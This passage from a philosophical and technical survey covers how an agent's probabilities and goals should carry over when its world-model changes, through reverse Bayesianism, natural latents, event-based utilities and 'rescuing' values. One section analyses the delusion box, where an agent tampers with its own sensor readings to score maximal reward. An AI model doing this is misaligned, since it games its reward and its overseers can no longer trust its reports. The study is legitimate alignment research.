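Suppose an agent gives rain 0.4 and sun 0.6, then hears of snow and gives it 0.2. Rain and sun have to share the remaining 0.8 in the same proportion as before:

$$0.8\times0.4=0.32,\qquad 0.8\times0.6=0.48.$$

The name comes from running Bayes' rule backwards. If the agent later learns that it won't snow, ordinary updating divides both numbers by 0.8, which returns them to 0.4 and 0.6.

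Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. One is that a discovery shouldn't change the agent's preference between two bets that pay the same in all the newly discovered cases. If the agent would rather win £10 on sun than £10 on rain, it should still prefer that after hearing of snow, provided both bets pay the same if it snows. They also assume that the agent's ranking of lotteries over familiar outcomes stays the same, so the old outcomes keep their utilities and the agent only has to value the new ones. That works for snow, but it assumes the agent can still recognise each old outcome, so it wouldn't help Dai's robot find its coins.

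In their framework, a state of the world lists the outcome of every available act. With two acts and two possible outcomes, there are $2^2=4$ states. Adding a third outcome gives $3^2=9$ states, the four old ones and five new ones, and the agent must move some probability from the old states to the new ones. Adding a third act instead gives $2^3=8$ states, because each old state splits in two according to the new act's outcome. The agent then divides each old state's probability between its two halves.

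The agent can also learn that something it thought impossible is possible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever were breeding in the bowls. The doctors gave "the bowls spread fever" a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can't raise. Karni and Vierø allow the new possibility to gain probability by reducing the probabilities of the other states by the same proportion.

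The rule doesn't determine how much probability a new possibility should get, or how to divide the probability of an old one that splits. Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's starting probabilities either. That is a fair comparison, but the agent still has to work out these probabilities, because whether to take boots depends on how likely snow is.

### When the discovery is itself evidence

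The rule is plausible when the new possibility doesn't affect how the old ones compare. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give cases where it does. In one, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, go into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship than it did before, and changing that ratio seems reasonable.

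The same thing can happen when a category merely splits. You think tonight's film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy, and then realise that its language could be easy or hard. You know the cinema's owner has simple tastes, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Say you give easy language a probability of 0.8, and think 70% of easy films and 30% of hard ones are thrillers. The probability of a thriller is then

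$$0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3=0.62,$$

not 0.5. You always knew about the owner, but you couldn't use that knowledge until you had the distinction.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, found a more basic difficulty. In the example, you are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give each of them a 0.5 probability of being the singer, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" must stay equally probable, the other tenant gets zero probability of being the singer.

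Applying the rule only to the most specific possibilities (Bob and the landlord in the example above) does not solve the problem, as Mahtani's next example shows. In it, you are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The table gives reasonable probabilities before and after you learn this, with 0.2 for the new possibility.

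| | Before | After | Ratio that should stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord 0.5, tenant (Bob) 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | Landlord to Bob |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, tails (lion) 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 | Heads to tails |

The two cases have the same structure and the same starting probabilities but different correct answers, so no rule based only on those probabilities and the logical relations between the possibilities can get both right.

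### The replies

One defence of the rule is that "they are having an affair" means something different once you have thought of the party, so the old proposition never changed its probability. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc, and the rule would then apply to almost nothing. Another defence divides the discovery into two steps. The agent first makes room for the party while keeping its old probabilities in the same proportions, then revises them as if it had received evidence. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the steps to justify the revision. That seems too strict, since working out what a new idea implies takes time and can reasonably change an agent's mind. But this defence also makes the rule less useful, because the agent's final probabilities may be far from the proportional ones.

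de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that ordinary Bayesian theory can cope, because it treats every discovery as a refinement. Suppose the agent had given 0.32 to rain, 0.48 to sun and 0.2 to "something else". When it hears of snow, it only has to divide the 0.2, and rain and sun stay where they are. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of "something else" when it can't describe what that includes. An engineer might still reserve some probability for surprises, which is a modest precaution, but would have to guess how much.

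Mahtani explains this by saying that people have attitudes to possibilities they aren't conscious of. Another tenant would astonish you if you had stayed in the flat many times, but would hardly surprise you on a first visit. On this view, these attitudes determine how your probabilities should change. The philosopher Richard Bradley, whose version of the rule Mahtani criticised, accepted the counterexamples but not this explanation. He objected that someone who has never heard of a quetzal might be disposed to bet at even odds that quetzals can fly, but that this disposition is no reason to believe it.

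Two papers extend the rule to larger changes. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery rule out some of the old possibilities. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, considers an agent that is slightly unsure of its own probabilities. Suppose it gives 90% weight to the view that two possibilities are equally likely and 10% to the view that one is twice as likely as the other, and acts on whichever view has the most weight. After a discovery, it must extend each view to cover the new possibilities, and the ratio rule allows many ways to do this. If the agent splits the 90% evenly among ten extensions of the first view, each gets 9%. If it considers only one extension of the second view, that one keeps its 10%, so the agent now acts on it. The agent appears to have broken the ratio rule, even though it followed the rule when extending each view.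 An agent that averaged over all the views, instead of acting on one, would keep the same ratio as before.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, offers the most useful reply. The agent should first revise its set of possibilities, and only then extend its probabilities to the new set. This revision includes deciding what each old possibility corresponds to in the new set. In the flat, the old "tenant" becomes Bob alone, and in the coin toss, the old "tails" becomes "lion or Stonehenge". Once the agent has made that choice, the ratio rule gives the right answer in both cases. The agent therefore needs a translation map before it can apply the rule, just as Armstrong's refactoring needs $q$.

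You had different reasons for the two probabilities of 0.5, and those reasons show which map to use. You gave Bob 0.5 because you counted two people who might be singing, and now there may be three. You gave tails 0.5 because the coin is fair, whatever picture is on it. An agent that stored only the numbers couldn't tell the two cases apart, so it should also store the reason for each probability.

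## Can values be stated so that they need no translation?

An agent that translates its goal whenever its concepts change has to keep its training records and consult them each time. Its designers could avoid that work by stating the goal in terms that stay the same when the world-model changes. Researchers have tried stating goals in terms of sensor readings, descriptions, events, variables that different models are bound to share, and predicted outcomes.

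### Sensor readings

The simplest candidates are values defined in terms of the agent's own sensor readings. A new model changes the hidden states the agent infers from those readings, but not the readings themselves. A rule such as "score 1 whenever the thermometer shows 20 degrees" therefore gives the same score under any model, as long as nobody replaces the thermometer.

Unfortunately, an agent can often change its readings without changing anything else. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes the "delusion box", which Ring and Orseau invented to study this. The box sits between the environment and the agent and rewrites each reading by whatever rule $d$ the agent chooses. If the environment sends $o_e$, the agent sees $d(o_e)$.

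Let $p$ be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and suppose that the agent expects an average reward of $r<1$ if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$, because a working box can show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Not using it is worth at most $rp+(1-p)$, which generously assumes a perfect score in any world without a box. The box is therefore the better choice whenever

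$$p>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

For $r=0.8$ the threshold is about 0.83. An agent that finds the box can experiment with it until $p$ is close to 1, so it will pass any threshold of this kind. Ring and Orseau argued that agents built to reach a particular observation, or to predict their next observation, would use the box too. An agent that wants to predict well can use it to feed itself something predictable. Hibbard noted that their arguments are not complete proofs, but the incentive is clear enough.

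The problem remains if human judgement replaces the thermometer. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in a country that gets little attention, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. The pictures from other worlds include a news broadcast showing mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI could conclude that people mind massacres only when the news reports them.

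### A description to look up

Hibbard's remedy was to base the goal on the agent's model of the world in two steps. The agent first finds the most probable model $q_0$, given its history $h$ of actions and observations:

$$q_0=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q),$$

where $\rho$ gives shorter models more weight. The model allows for various hidden histories $z$ behind the observations, and the agent averages the utility over them:

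$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z).$$

The designers can't know $q_0$ in advance, so they write the goal as a description, and the agent searches $q_0$ for whatever fits it. For example, the goal might be to keep John Smith healthy, with Smith described by his name, address, photographs and recordings. If the agent's model changes, the agent searches again, and the description may fit a different part of the new model.

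One of Hibbard's examples shows why such an agent would leave the delusion box alone. A switch is on or off. Every fourth step it takes a new position at random, and otherwise it stays put. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the switch's next position. It can be sure of three guesses in four and gets the other right half the time, so its average is

$$\frac{3\times1+0.5}{4}=0.875.$$

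If the agent turns on the box, it can no longer see the switch, and its average score drops to 0.5. If the goal were instead to guess the next *reading*, the agent could use the box to make every reading match its guess and get a perfect score of 1.

Hibbard offered two worked examples, not a general proof. The protection works only while the agent needs accurate readings to estimate hidden facts. In a fully deterministic world, an agent that had learned the right model could predict everything without looking, so this goal would give it no reason to keep its readings accurate.

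The larger difficulty is finding a match for the goal's description in the agent's model. In Hibbard's other example, the agent sees two of the environment's three on-off variables, and its goal refers to the third. This works because the agent's readings cycle through seven patterns that two variables couldn't produce, so it learns a model with exactly one hidden variable. Hibbard acknowledged that a description may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps learning in the hope of a match, and that it may match several things. If a later model divided the hidden variable into two, the description would fit both and the goal would be split between them.

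Hibbard left the matching to recognition algorithms and expected designers to write descriptions flexible enough for the physical world. But an algorithm that determines whether a carbon-14 diamond matches the description of a diamond also determines what the agent values. Hibbard also proved, under some assumptions, that an agent will not choose to change its own utility function. Under those assumptions, the agent would keep its description and matching procedure even if the matches were wrong.

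The proposal still has one advantage over translating from model to model. Photographs and recordings are source evidence, so the agent can compare each new model with them instead of with its previous match.

### Values for events

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski traced the need for translation to the common assumption that a utility function scores complete physical configurations of the universe. On this view, if the universe consists of quarks and an agent cares about happiness, its utility function has to include a happiness detector that works on quarks. If a new theory of physics did away with quarks, the detector would have no input.

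Demski recommended a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker that assigns values directly to events, such as "there is a diamond in the vault". The agent can have beliefs and preferences about tables without first defining tables in terms of particles. The framework doesn't need completely specified worlds, since any event can be divided into more specific ones without end.

The values do have to fit together. If events $A$ and $B$ can't both happen, the value of "$A$ or $B$" must be the average of their values, weighted by probability:

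$$V(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,V(A)+P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

Suppose a collector values "there is a diamond in the vault" at 10, and then learns that some diamonds come from laboratories and others from mines. If there is a diamond in the vault, the collector gives a probability of 0.7 that it is laboratory-grown and 0.3 that it is mined. The collector could value both kinds at 10, or the grown kind at 4 and the mined kind at 24:

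$$0.7\times10+0.3\times10=10,\qquad 0.7\times4+0.3\times24=10.$$

Both pairs are coherent, and so are infinitely many others. The rule fixes the average and leaves the split open.

The collector can put off choosing a split only while the mixture stays the same. If laboratories become more productive and the probabilities shift to 0.9 and 0.1, the collector who values both kinds equally still values the diamond in the vault at 10, but the other collector now values it at $0.9\times4+0.1\times24=6$. The old event is still well defined, but its value now depends on the split, which the old preference did not specify.

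Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, reviewed the post and agreed that the problem of ontology is real, but she thought the framework gave "some hint of a solution at best". In her view, a full solution would have to specify the language in which an agent describes events, explain how observations change the values it assigns to them, and include theorems showing that an agent following these rules acts sensibly. Demski hoped to fill the gaps with *logical induction*, which lets an agent revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit with a set of bets. Kosoy didn't think the post had shown that this would work.

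They also disagreed about goals that no computer can evaluate. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. If the button is never pressed, a program that reads the world's history day by day will never reach a verdict. Demski pointed out that the agent needs only a probability that it will press the button eventually. Say it starts with a 0.1 probability of never pressing and spreads the rest over the days, giving each day half as much as the day before. The expected value begins at 8 and falls to about −5.6 after five days without a press.

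Kosoy replied that even this probability can be impossible to compute. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. The agent can compute the chance of a press by any given day, but no program can compute the chance that a press ever happens. She also doubted that anyone needs goals of this sort. Her objection about language matters more here, because an ontological crisis changes the language in which events are stated.

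### Computations instead of objects

Kosoy's own approach, described with Appel in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, uses an agent whose hypotheses cover both the results of computations and the physical state of the universe. Each hypothesis can describe physical states in its own ontology, such as atoms in one and quantum fields in another. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* then determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running. The agent's utility function scores those computations, so the designers can change the agent's model of physics without changing its goal.

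Roughly, a universe runs a program if its physical state depends on the program's output. This test is trivial for an agent already certain of the output, as anyone is with $2+2$. With ordinary probabilities, the transform gives the useless answer that nearly every program is always running. The "infra-Bayesian" remedy is to represent uncertainty by a set of probability distributions instead of one, so that the agent can leave some outputs open.

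The approach imposes a restriction called the *monotonicity principle*. The agent can never treat the universe running an additional computation as a loss. If suffering is a computation, the agent can't prefer a universe without it to an otherwise identical universe that contains it. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet", though the theory was still her best guess. The approach also suits some goals better than others. A happy mind is plausibly a computation, but a diamond isn't, so the diamond maximiser would still have to identify diamonds in each new physics.

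### What people's values are about

The proposals so far leave open what a person's values refer to, which is the subject of *The Pointers Problem*. Someone can hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. That hope isn't about sense data, since the person may never have an experience that bears on it. It isn't about the person's estimate either, because a comforting lie wouldn't fulfil it, and it isn't about atoms, because people had such hopes long before anyone knew of atoms.

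Wentworth argues that values depend on *latent variables*, the things in a person's world-model that the person infers from the senses instead of observing directly. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are latent variables. Some latent variables may correspond to nothing in the real world. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, and wants the ghosts to actually be happy, it is unclear what a helpful AI should do if ghosts don't exist.

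If an AI trying to help a person plans with that person's model of the world, it inherits the person's mistakes and predicts badly. If it plans with its own better model, that model may lack the variables that the person's values depend on. Observing what people do only partly solves this problem, because choices depend on beliefs as well as values, and nobody's choices reveal how much they value the happiness of strangers they can't affect.

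Wentworth was more hopeful about trees. The concept of a tree describes a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and someone who has examined one tree can predict a good deal about the next. An alien with a completely different world-model would still benefit from noticing the pattern. This suggests looking for concepts so useful for prediction that any good model must contain them.

### Variables that any good model contains

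The guarantee of translation that Wentworth and Lorell proved rests on this idea. It covers a variable $\Lambda$ that they call a *natural latent*, which has to explain everything that two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, have in common (*mediation*):

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda).$$

Either part alone must also reveal it (*redundancy*):

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0.$$

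Here $H(\Lambda\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows $X$.

If another model makes the same predictions about the two parts, any variable $\Lambda'$ in it that explains the connection between them determines $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda'$ is also a natural latent, each determines the other, so the two models share a concept under different names.

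Real concepts meet the conditions only roughly, so the approximate version matters more. If redundancy fails by at most $\varepsilon$ bits for each part, and $\Lambda'$ explains the connection up to an error of $\delta$ bits, then

$$H(\Lambda\mid\Lambda')\le\delta+2\varepsilon.$$

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. Suppose an agent's old model says a coin "favours heads" if a batch of 1,000 flips had more heads than tails, while its new model uses the coin's exact bias. A second batch of 1,000 flips almost always has the same majority as the first, and seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about whether the first had more heads. The batches are independent given the bias, so $\delta=0$, and the old concept translates into the new terms to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for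 complete ignorance.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of a half. The bound is an average over the coins the agent expects to meet, and a planner can change which coins it meets. Suppose someone asks the agent to manufacture coins that favour heads, and more lopsided coins cost more to make. The cheapest solution might be a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time, which the old concept would barely distinguish from a fair one. So a translation that is reliable for describing the world may be unreliable for a goal, because pursuing the goal can lead the agent to the cases where the translation is worst.

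Many pairs $X_1$ and $X_2$ have no natural latent. For example, if they are the results of two unreliable tests for a disease, the disease explains why the results tend to agree, but neither result is enough to establish whether the patient has the disease, so redundancy fails. Two batches of 500 such tests, with independent errors, would come close to meeting both conditions. Whether a concept qualifies can therefore depend on how much evidence there is and how the two agents divide it, and they have to agree on the division.

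The missing friend's happiness may have no effect on anything that both models describe, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it. At best, the theorem covers happiness in the people one meets, and the agent has to extend the concept to everyone else.

### Do the things people value qualify?

Nobody has shown that happiness, fairness or honour is a natural latent, and researchers disagree about what to expect. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gave a probability of about 10–20% to a view he attributed to Eliezer Yudkowsky, that an advanced AI's concepts will be basically alien to people. Wentworth thought that if this view is right, nearly every technical plan for aligning such systems fails, because an instruction in human concepts can't be reliably expressed in the AI's.

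Yudkowsky replied more narrowly that he wouldn't be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI, but he expected its "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings, to differ more from human ones. His example was "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a property of the environment, and an AI that has no such thing as effort may not need a single category for it. He argued that human values are heavily reflective, and so is corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Another commenter added that much of what people value concerns their own emotions and their control over their own future.

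One reply was that an AI has to predict people, who act on their values. A model that represents those values explicitly should predict behaviour more efficiently, even if the AI has no similar values. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the AI will lack the concepts. But as the commenter who made the argument acknowledged, it gives no reason to think the AI's own goals will refer to those concepts. Other participants doubted that human values are coherent enough to extend reliably to unfamiliar situations. If they aren't, even a perfect translation would reproduce the incoherence.

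### Rewards for predicted outcomes

The last approach writes the reward as a list of outcomes and the weight of each. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed it to let an agent reuse what it learns in one task in another. They had finished the work by 2021. An outcome function $\sigma$ records which notable things happen when action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and the reward is

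$$r(s,a,s')=\sigma(s,a,s')^\top w.$$

In their example, an agent moves around a grid with green and red tiles. With weights $w=(10,-10)$, the agent earns 10 points for reaching a green tile and loses 10 for stepping on a red one. A more lenient task with the same outcomes has weights $(10,-1)$. The weights refer only to colours, so they apply to any grid, however its designer numbers the squares.

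Two states, even in different models, are *outcome equivalent* if every sequence of actions leads to the same expected outcomes from both. If the models also use the same weights, any fixed sequence of actions earns the same expected reward from either state. An agent can therefore match states across models by these outcomes and carry the weights over unchanged. The paper's test of this method used 660 small grid tasks with a single outcome, reaching the goal. The tasks had 2,544 states in total, which fell into only 370 kinds when compared by their outcomes over six moves. With four directions, there are $4^6=4{,}096$ sequences of six moves, and each additional move multiplies that number by four. Looking only three moves ahead reduced the 370 kinds to 217, but grouped together some that call for different actions.

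Vereecken and colleagues proved that an optimal strategy remains optimal when it moves between outcome-equivalent states if both tasks are "plannable". A task is plannable if a list of actions fixed in advance can do as well as a strategy that reacts to what happens, which is true of every deterministic task.

They also give a counterexample in which one task isn't plannable. Something similar can happen with a two-button machine. In the old model, each button pays 2 or nothing at random, so either is worth 1 on average, and an agent might as well take a guaranteed payment of 1 and leave. In the new model, a light shows which button will pay. A list of presses chosen in advance still earns 1 on average, so the two situations count as outcome equivalent. But an agent that looks at the light first can earn 2 every time, while one that copies its old strategy may take the guaranteed 1.

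New models often bring this kind of improvement because they reveal distinctions the agent can act on. The weights still apply after such a change, since money is worth what it was before, but the agent has to plan again instead of reusing its old strategy.

Carrying the weights over also assumes that both models can recognise the same outcomes. Vereecken and colleagues assume the outcomes are available, and their tiles are green or red in every task. If a new model distinguishes emerald from lime, someone has to decide whether both still count as green. An engineer can add a new kind of outcome to the list with a weight of zero, and every old reward stays correct. But if the coin-collecting robot gives zero weight to "the balance in the owner's app goes up", it treats money in an app as worthless. That may be wrong, and the old records wouldn't reveal the mistake.

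### What has to stay fixed

These proposals preserve different things, so it helps to ask what makes two statements of a goal equivalent. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) distinguishes a goal's form from its meaning. The form might be a table of rewards, and the meaning is the resulting ranking of possible strategies. Two different tables can therefore express the same goal.

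World-models can differ harmlessly in the same way. Abel and Ho give the example of driving to a new destination in a familiar town, where a mental map without the bicycle paths ranks all the driving routes exactly as a complete map does. But this holds only for the strategies being compared. If the driver buys a bicycle, the simpler map lacks the paths they now need. A translated goal can likewise rank every old strategy correctly and still be wrong about the new ones that a better model makes possible.

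| Goal stated in terms of | What has to stay fixed | When the old question returns |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | The sensors and their connection to the world | The agent can control the readings |
| A description matched to the model | The description and the matching procedure | Nothing fits, or several things do |
| Events | The language for stating events | An event divides into parts |
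| Computations | The set of possible computations | The goal concerns objects, or counts some computations as bad |
| Natural latents | Predictions about two agreed parts of the world | Neither part alone reveals the valued thing |
| Weighted outcomes | The list of outcomes and the means of detecting them | An outcome divides, or a new kind appears |

Failures are also easier to notice in some proposals than in others. Hibbard's agent can report that its description fits nothing, or fits two things, and ask for help. Engineers can test mediation and redundancy on data before they rely on a concept. But an agent with a delusion box sees a perfect score, and an outcome with a weight of zero produces no error message. For a goal that must last through several model changes, the safest starting point is probably a description with its original examples attached, because someone can check each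 new match against the examples.

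## Should an agent still value a thing that turns out to be something else?

A description with examples attached can help an agent find something from its old model in its new one, but the agent still has to decide whether to value what it finds. Suppose it values happiness, searches its new model of the brain, and finds a pattern of nerve signals that fits every example. It could conclude that happiness is this pattern, or that happiness never existed. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends the default rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, the agent should transfer X's value to Y. The name echoes "saving the phenomena", an old maxim in astronomy that a new theory must reproduce the observations people already had.

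### Heat and moving particles

Arbital describes a thought experiment about people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world to be warm, and just feeling warm wouldn't satisfy them. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. When these people picture moving particles, they feel nothing, however fast the particles go. Some of them despair, because it seems to them that the universe contains no heat and that their nerves have been fooling them.

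People who despair on learning that heat is only moving particles are mixing a fact with a value judgement. Heat isn't one of the basic ingredients of the universe, but no experiment supports the judgement that only basic ingredients can have value. Fast-moving particles don't feel valuable to them because human emotions respond to the picture of the world that people are born with, not one they learned in a physics class. Arbital recommends imagining warmth whenever one pictures fast-moving particles. This isn't self-deception, because people were enjoying the motion in warm water all along, and learning what heat is doesn't change anyone's preference for a warm summer over a cold winter.

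Heat is an easy case because people can see how the motion of particles explains everything heat does. Fast particles jostle slow ones, so heat flows from hot things to cold ones, and violent shaking breaks the bonds that hold ice together. Nobody can yet trace the steps from nerve signals to happiness, so equating them may feel like obeying an arbitrary rule. Arbital argues that the same reasoning should apply however hard the link is to picture. That seems right about value, but people also use the link to check that they have equated the right things. Someone who couldn't see how motion melts ice would have less reason to equate heat with motion rather than, say, electric charge.

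The rule is less helpful if these people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. Chillies contain capsaicin, a chemical that activates the same nerve receptor as high temperatures but hardly warms the mouth. By default, both kinds of heat keep their value. But after learning this, people might also decide that they had only ever wanted high temperatures and had been mistaken about chillies. The old value has splintered, much as "diamond" did over carbon-14, and the rule "Y takes over X's value" doesn't determine which Y.

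### Why consistency cannot decide

Arbital compares three agents. The first has positive feelings about heat, has just learned about particles, and is confused because it knows that its views don't fit together. The second has erased all its feelings about heat. The third values particle motion the way people used to value warmth.

The indifferent agent and the heat-valuing agent are both content to stay as they are. Suppose each has ten logs and can burn a log for 3 units of warmth or trade it for 2 units of music. Both agents give each unit of music 1 point, and the heat-valuing agent also gives each unit of warmth 1 point. The table shows how each agent would score its own future.

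| Agent doing the scoring | If it keeps its values | If it adopts the other agent's values |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to heat | 20 (trades every log) | 0 (burns every log) |
| Values heat | 30 (burns every log) | 20 (trades every log) |

Each of the two consistent agents does better by its own standard if it doesn't change. The confused agent wants to be consistent, but becoming either of them would achieve that, so this desire doesn't determine which one it should become.

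Arbital therefore appeals to the intuitions the confused agent still has, and suggests that it isn't very sensible to end up as an agent for which everything is worth zero. This appeal is partly circular, because "should" is itself one of the concepts that may need rescuing. Many people feel that rightness must be a basic property of the universe that would compel any mind that knew about it. If no such property exists, they have to rescue "should" before they can use it to recommend rescuing anything else. Arbital accepts this circularity and replies that the rescue is at least right by the standard of the rescued concept, though an agent that had discarded the concept would be equally untroubled by having done so.

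People have some protection against wrongly giving up a value because they can't edit their own emotions. Someone who decides that warmth is worthless still enjoys a fire and may change their mind. An AI that could rewrite itself might delete the value along with any reason to restore it, so its designers have good grounds for leaving it confused about the value until someone has checked its reasoning.

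### Could the answer be that nothing has value?

Wei Dai, who invented the coin-collecting robot, doubted that a rescue is always possible. In his view, people's everyday models treat the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic. Another person's pain is like a tag attached to that person, and being selfish means giving special treatment to the object labelled "self". Physics contains neither the tag nor the label. Evolution assembled the everyday picture from whatever worked, so there may be no principled way to translate it. Many people object to moral arbitrariness, so they would reject a translation that somebody simply picked. Dai concluded that feelings of nihilism would be legitimate if no principled translation exists and other approaches to moral philosophy also fail. He thought nobody knew enough to rule this out.

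One reader replied that the problem has too many solutions. If the robot only has to keep collecting coins in the old house, countless scoring rules over particles would work. This makes it likely that a translation exists, but Dai's worry was about how to choose one without being arbitrary.

Another reply offers a principled choice of map. As in Armstrong's refactoring, a map from the new model to the old one carries the value over, but here the map is the process in a person's head that turns the physical world into an everyday picture. That process makes mistakes, and in poor light it may label a waxwork as a person. The translated goal would then value the waxwork as a person. Correcting this requires judging which labels are errors, and for an unfamiliar kind of mind that judgement may be what is in dispute.

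Nihilism also gives nobody a reason to act differently. Wanting justice for the oppressed and wanting to sit down after a long day are both just wants. If the lack of a true morality took away the reason to act on one, it would take away the reason to act on the other, so it can't be a reason to sit down instead of seeking justice. Even someone 99% convinced of nihilism should act as though it were false, because possibilities in which every plan is worth zero don't affect which plan is best, as with the diamond maximiser.

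But the same argument kept the diamond maximiser attached to fundamental carbon. By this argument, someone who thinks that only god-given purposes matter, and that there is a one in a thousand chance that gods exist, should go on acting like a believer. The argument works the same way whatever a person thinks value depends on, so it can't show that they are right.

Nihilism can still hurt people. One of Dai's readers described being sad for about two weeks after concluding that the universe has no meaning, then recovering with the thought that their mind happens to be one that cares. In *Don't Stop Believing (Hold onto That Warm Fuzzy Feeling)*, Elliott and Isserow argue that an ordinary person who could learn the truth about moral nihilism probably shouldn't, given plausible assumptions about what people prefer. This would be dangerous advice for an AI agent, because one that avoided evidence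 about its goal might never discover that the goal no longer referred to anything.

### Keeping the old concepts and patching them

Dai observed that people rarely translate their values. They keep their everyday picture of the world and add rules for consulting physics when a problem calls for it, an approach Dai thought rather clever. A doctor, for example, thinks of the patient as a person in pain and turns to biochemistry to choose a dose, without ever having to decide which movements of particles count as pain.

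Patching may explain why physics students seldom change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. A participant in a later debate cited these students as evidence that people easily carry their goals from one ontology to another. Their example shows that patching works, but it is little evidence that people can translate their values, because nobody asks the students to restate their tastes in terms of wave functions.

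Dai expected patches to fail in a future with vast numbers of copied minds, or with minds merged into groups that have no clear boundaries. A town of 1,000 people might give everyone an equal vote without ever needing to decide whether it is counting bodies, minds or points of view. Suppose one resident then moves into a computer and makes 1,000 copies of herself. If each copy is a person, she and her copies have 1,001 of the 2,000 votes, enough to win every election. If they are all one person, 1,000 thinking beings have no vote of their own, even after their lives have diverged.

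Copying also undermines the label "self". In *Never forget where you came from*, Moore and Gottlieb summarise two cases from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the "Branch Line" case, a machine makes a copy of you while you are still alive. The copy isn't you, but Parfit argued that you have as much reason for special concern about it as about your own future. The "Combined Spectrum" is a range of ever larger changes to a person's body and mind, and in some cases along it, "Will that be me?" is an empty question. Parfit concluded that personal identity isn't what matters. If he was right, a selfish agent can't just look for its old label in the new model, because what it cares about can come in degrees and belong to several beings at once.

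Refusing to let a concept change also has drawbacks. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and treat "the Ant Hill" as sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants but keep the ants on Earth, because a hill adapted to space would violate the concept. The ants might have liked to spread, even if their hills had to be slightly different.

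### Things that never existed

An agent can transfer the value it placed on an old concept to something in its new world-model that has the effects attributed to the old one. For example, an agent that valued heat can value particle motion instead, because particle motion melts ice and warms hands. Heat still exists in this case, although it isn't fundamental. Ghosts don't exist, because nothing has the effects attributed to them, so an agent that valued ghosts has nothing to transfer that value to.

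Learning that a valued thing doesn't exist sometimes requires no change of values. In an example from Thane Ruthenis, a participant in several of these debates, a boy comes home expecting a cake and learns that his mother didn't bake one. He still likes cake, and the world just has less of it than he thought. Someone who wanted ghosts to be happy could likewise keep the wish and accept that nothing can fulfil it. The question is harder when the missing thing was the reason for valuing everything else. Many believers, for example, think that God is what makes other things good.

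A participant in the discussion of *The Pointers Problem* gave the example of people who justify almost everything by the happiness of their ancestors, then stop believing that their ancestors live on. A family like this might feed its poor cousins, tend the graves, refuse to sell its fields and bar daughters from inheriting, all for the ancestors' sake. It might also love dancing, which it never needed a reason to do. The participant listed four possible responses to losing this belief.

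| Response | What the family preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every value that rested on the ancestors | Dancing | All four customs, including feeding the cousins |
| Keep the customs without the ancestors | Everything it does | Its reason for doing it |
| Honour the ancestors in a more abstract sense | Everything it does, and a version of the reason | The belief that anyone is there to be pleased |
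| Keep most customs and revise those the belief had distorted | Probably feeding the cousins | Perhaps the rule against daughters |

A family that keeps its ancestors' customs for their own sake will act like one that honours what the ancestors stood for, until something new happens. If a buyer offers enough money for one field that the family could feed the cousins permanently, the first family will refuse, but the second might sell, much as a court redirects a bequest to a related purpose.

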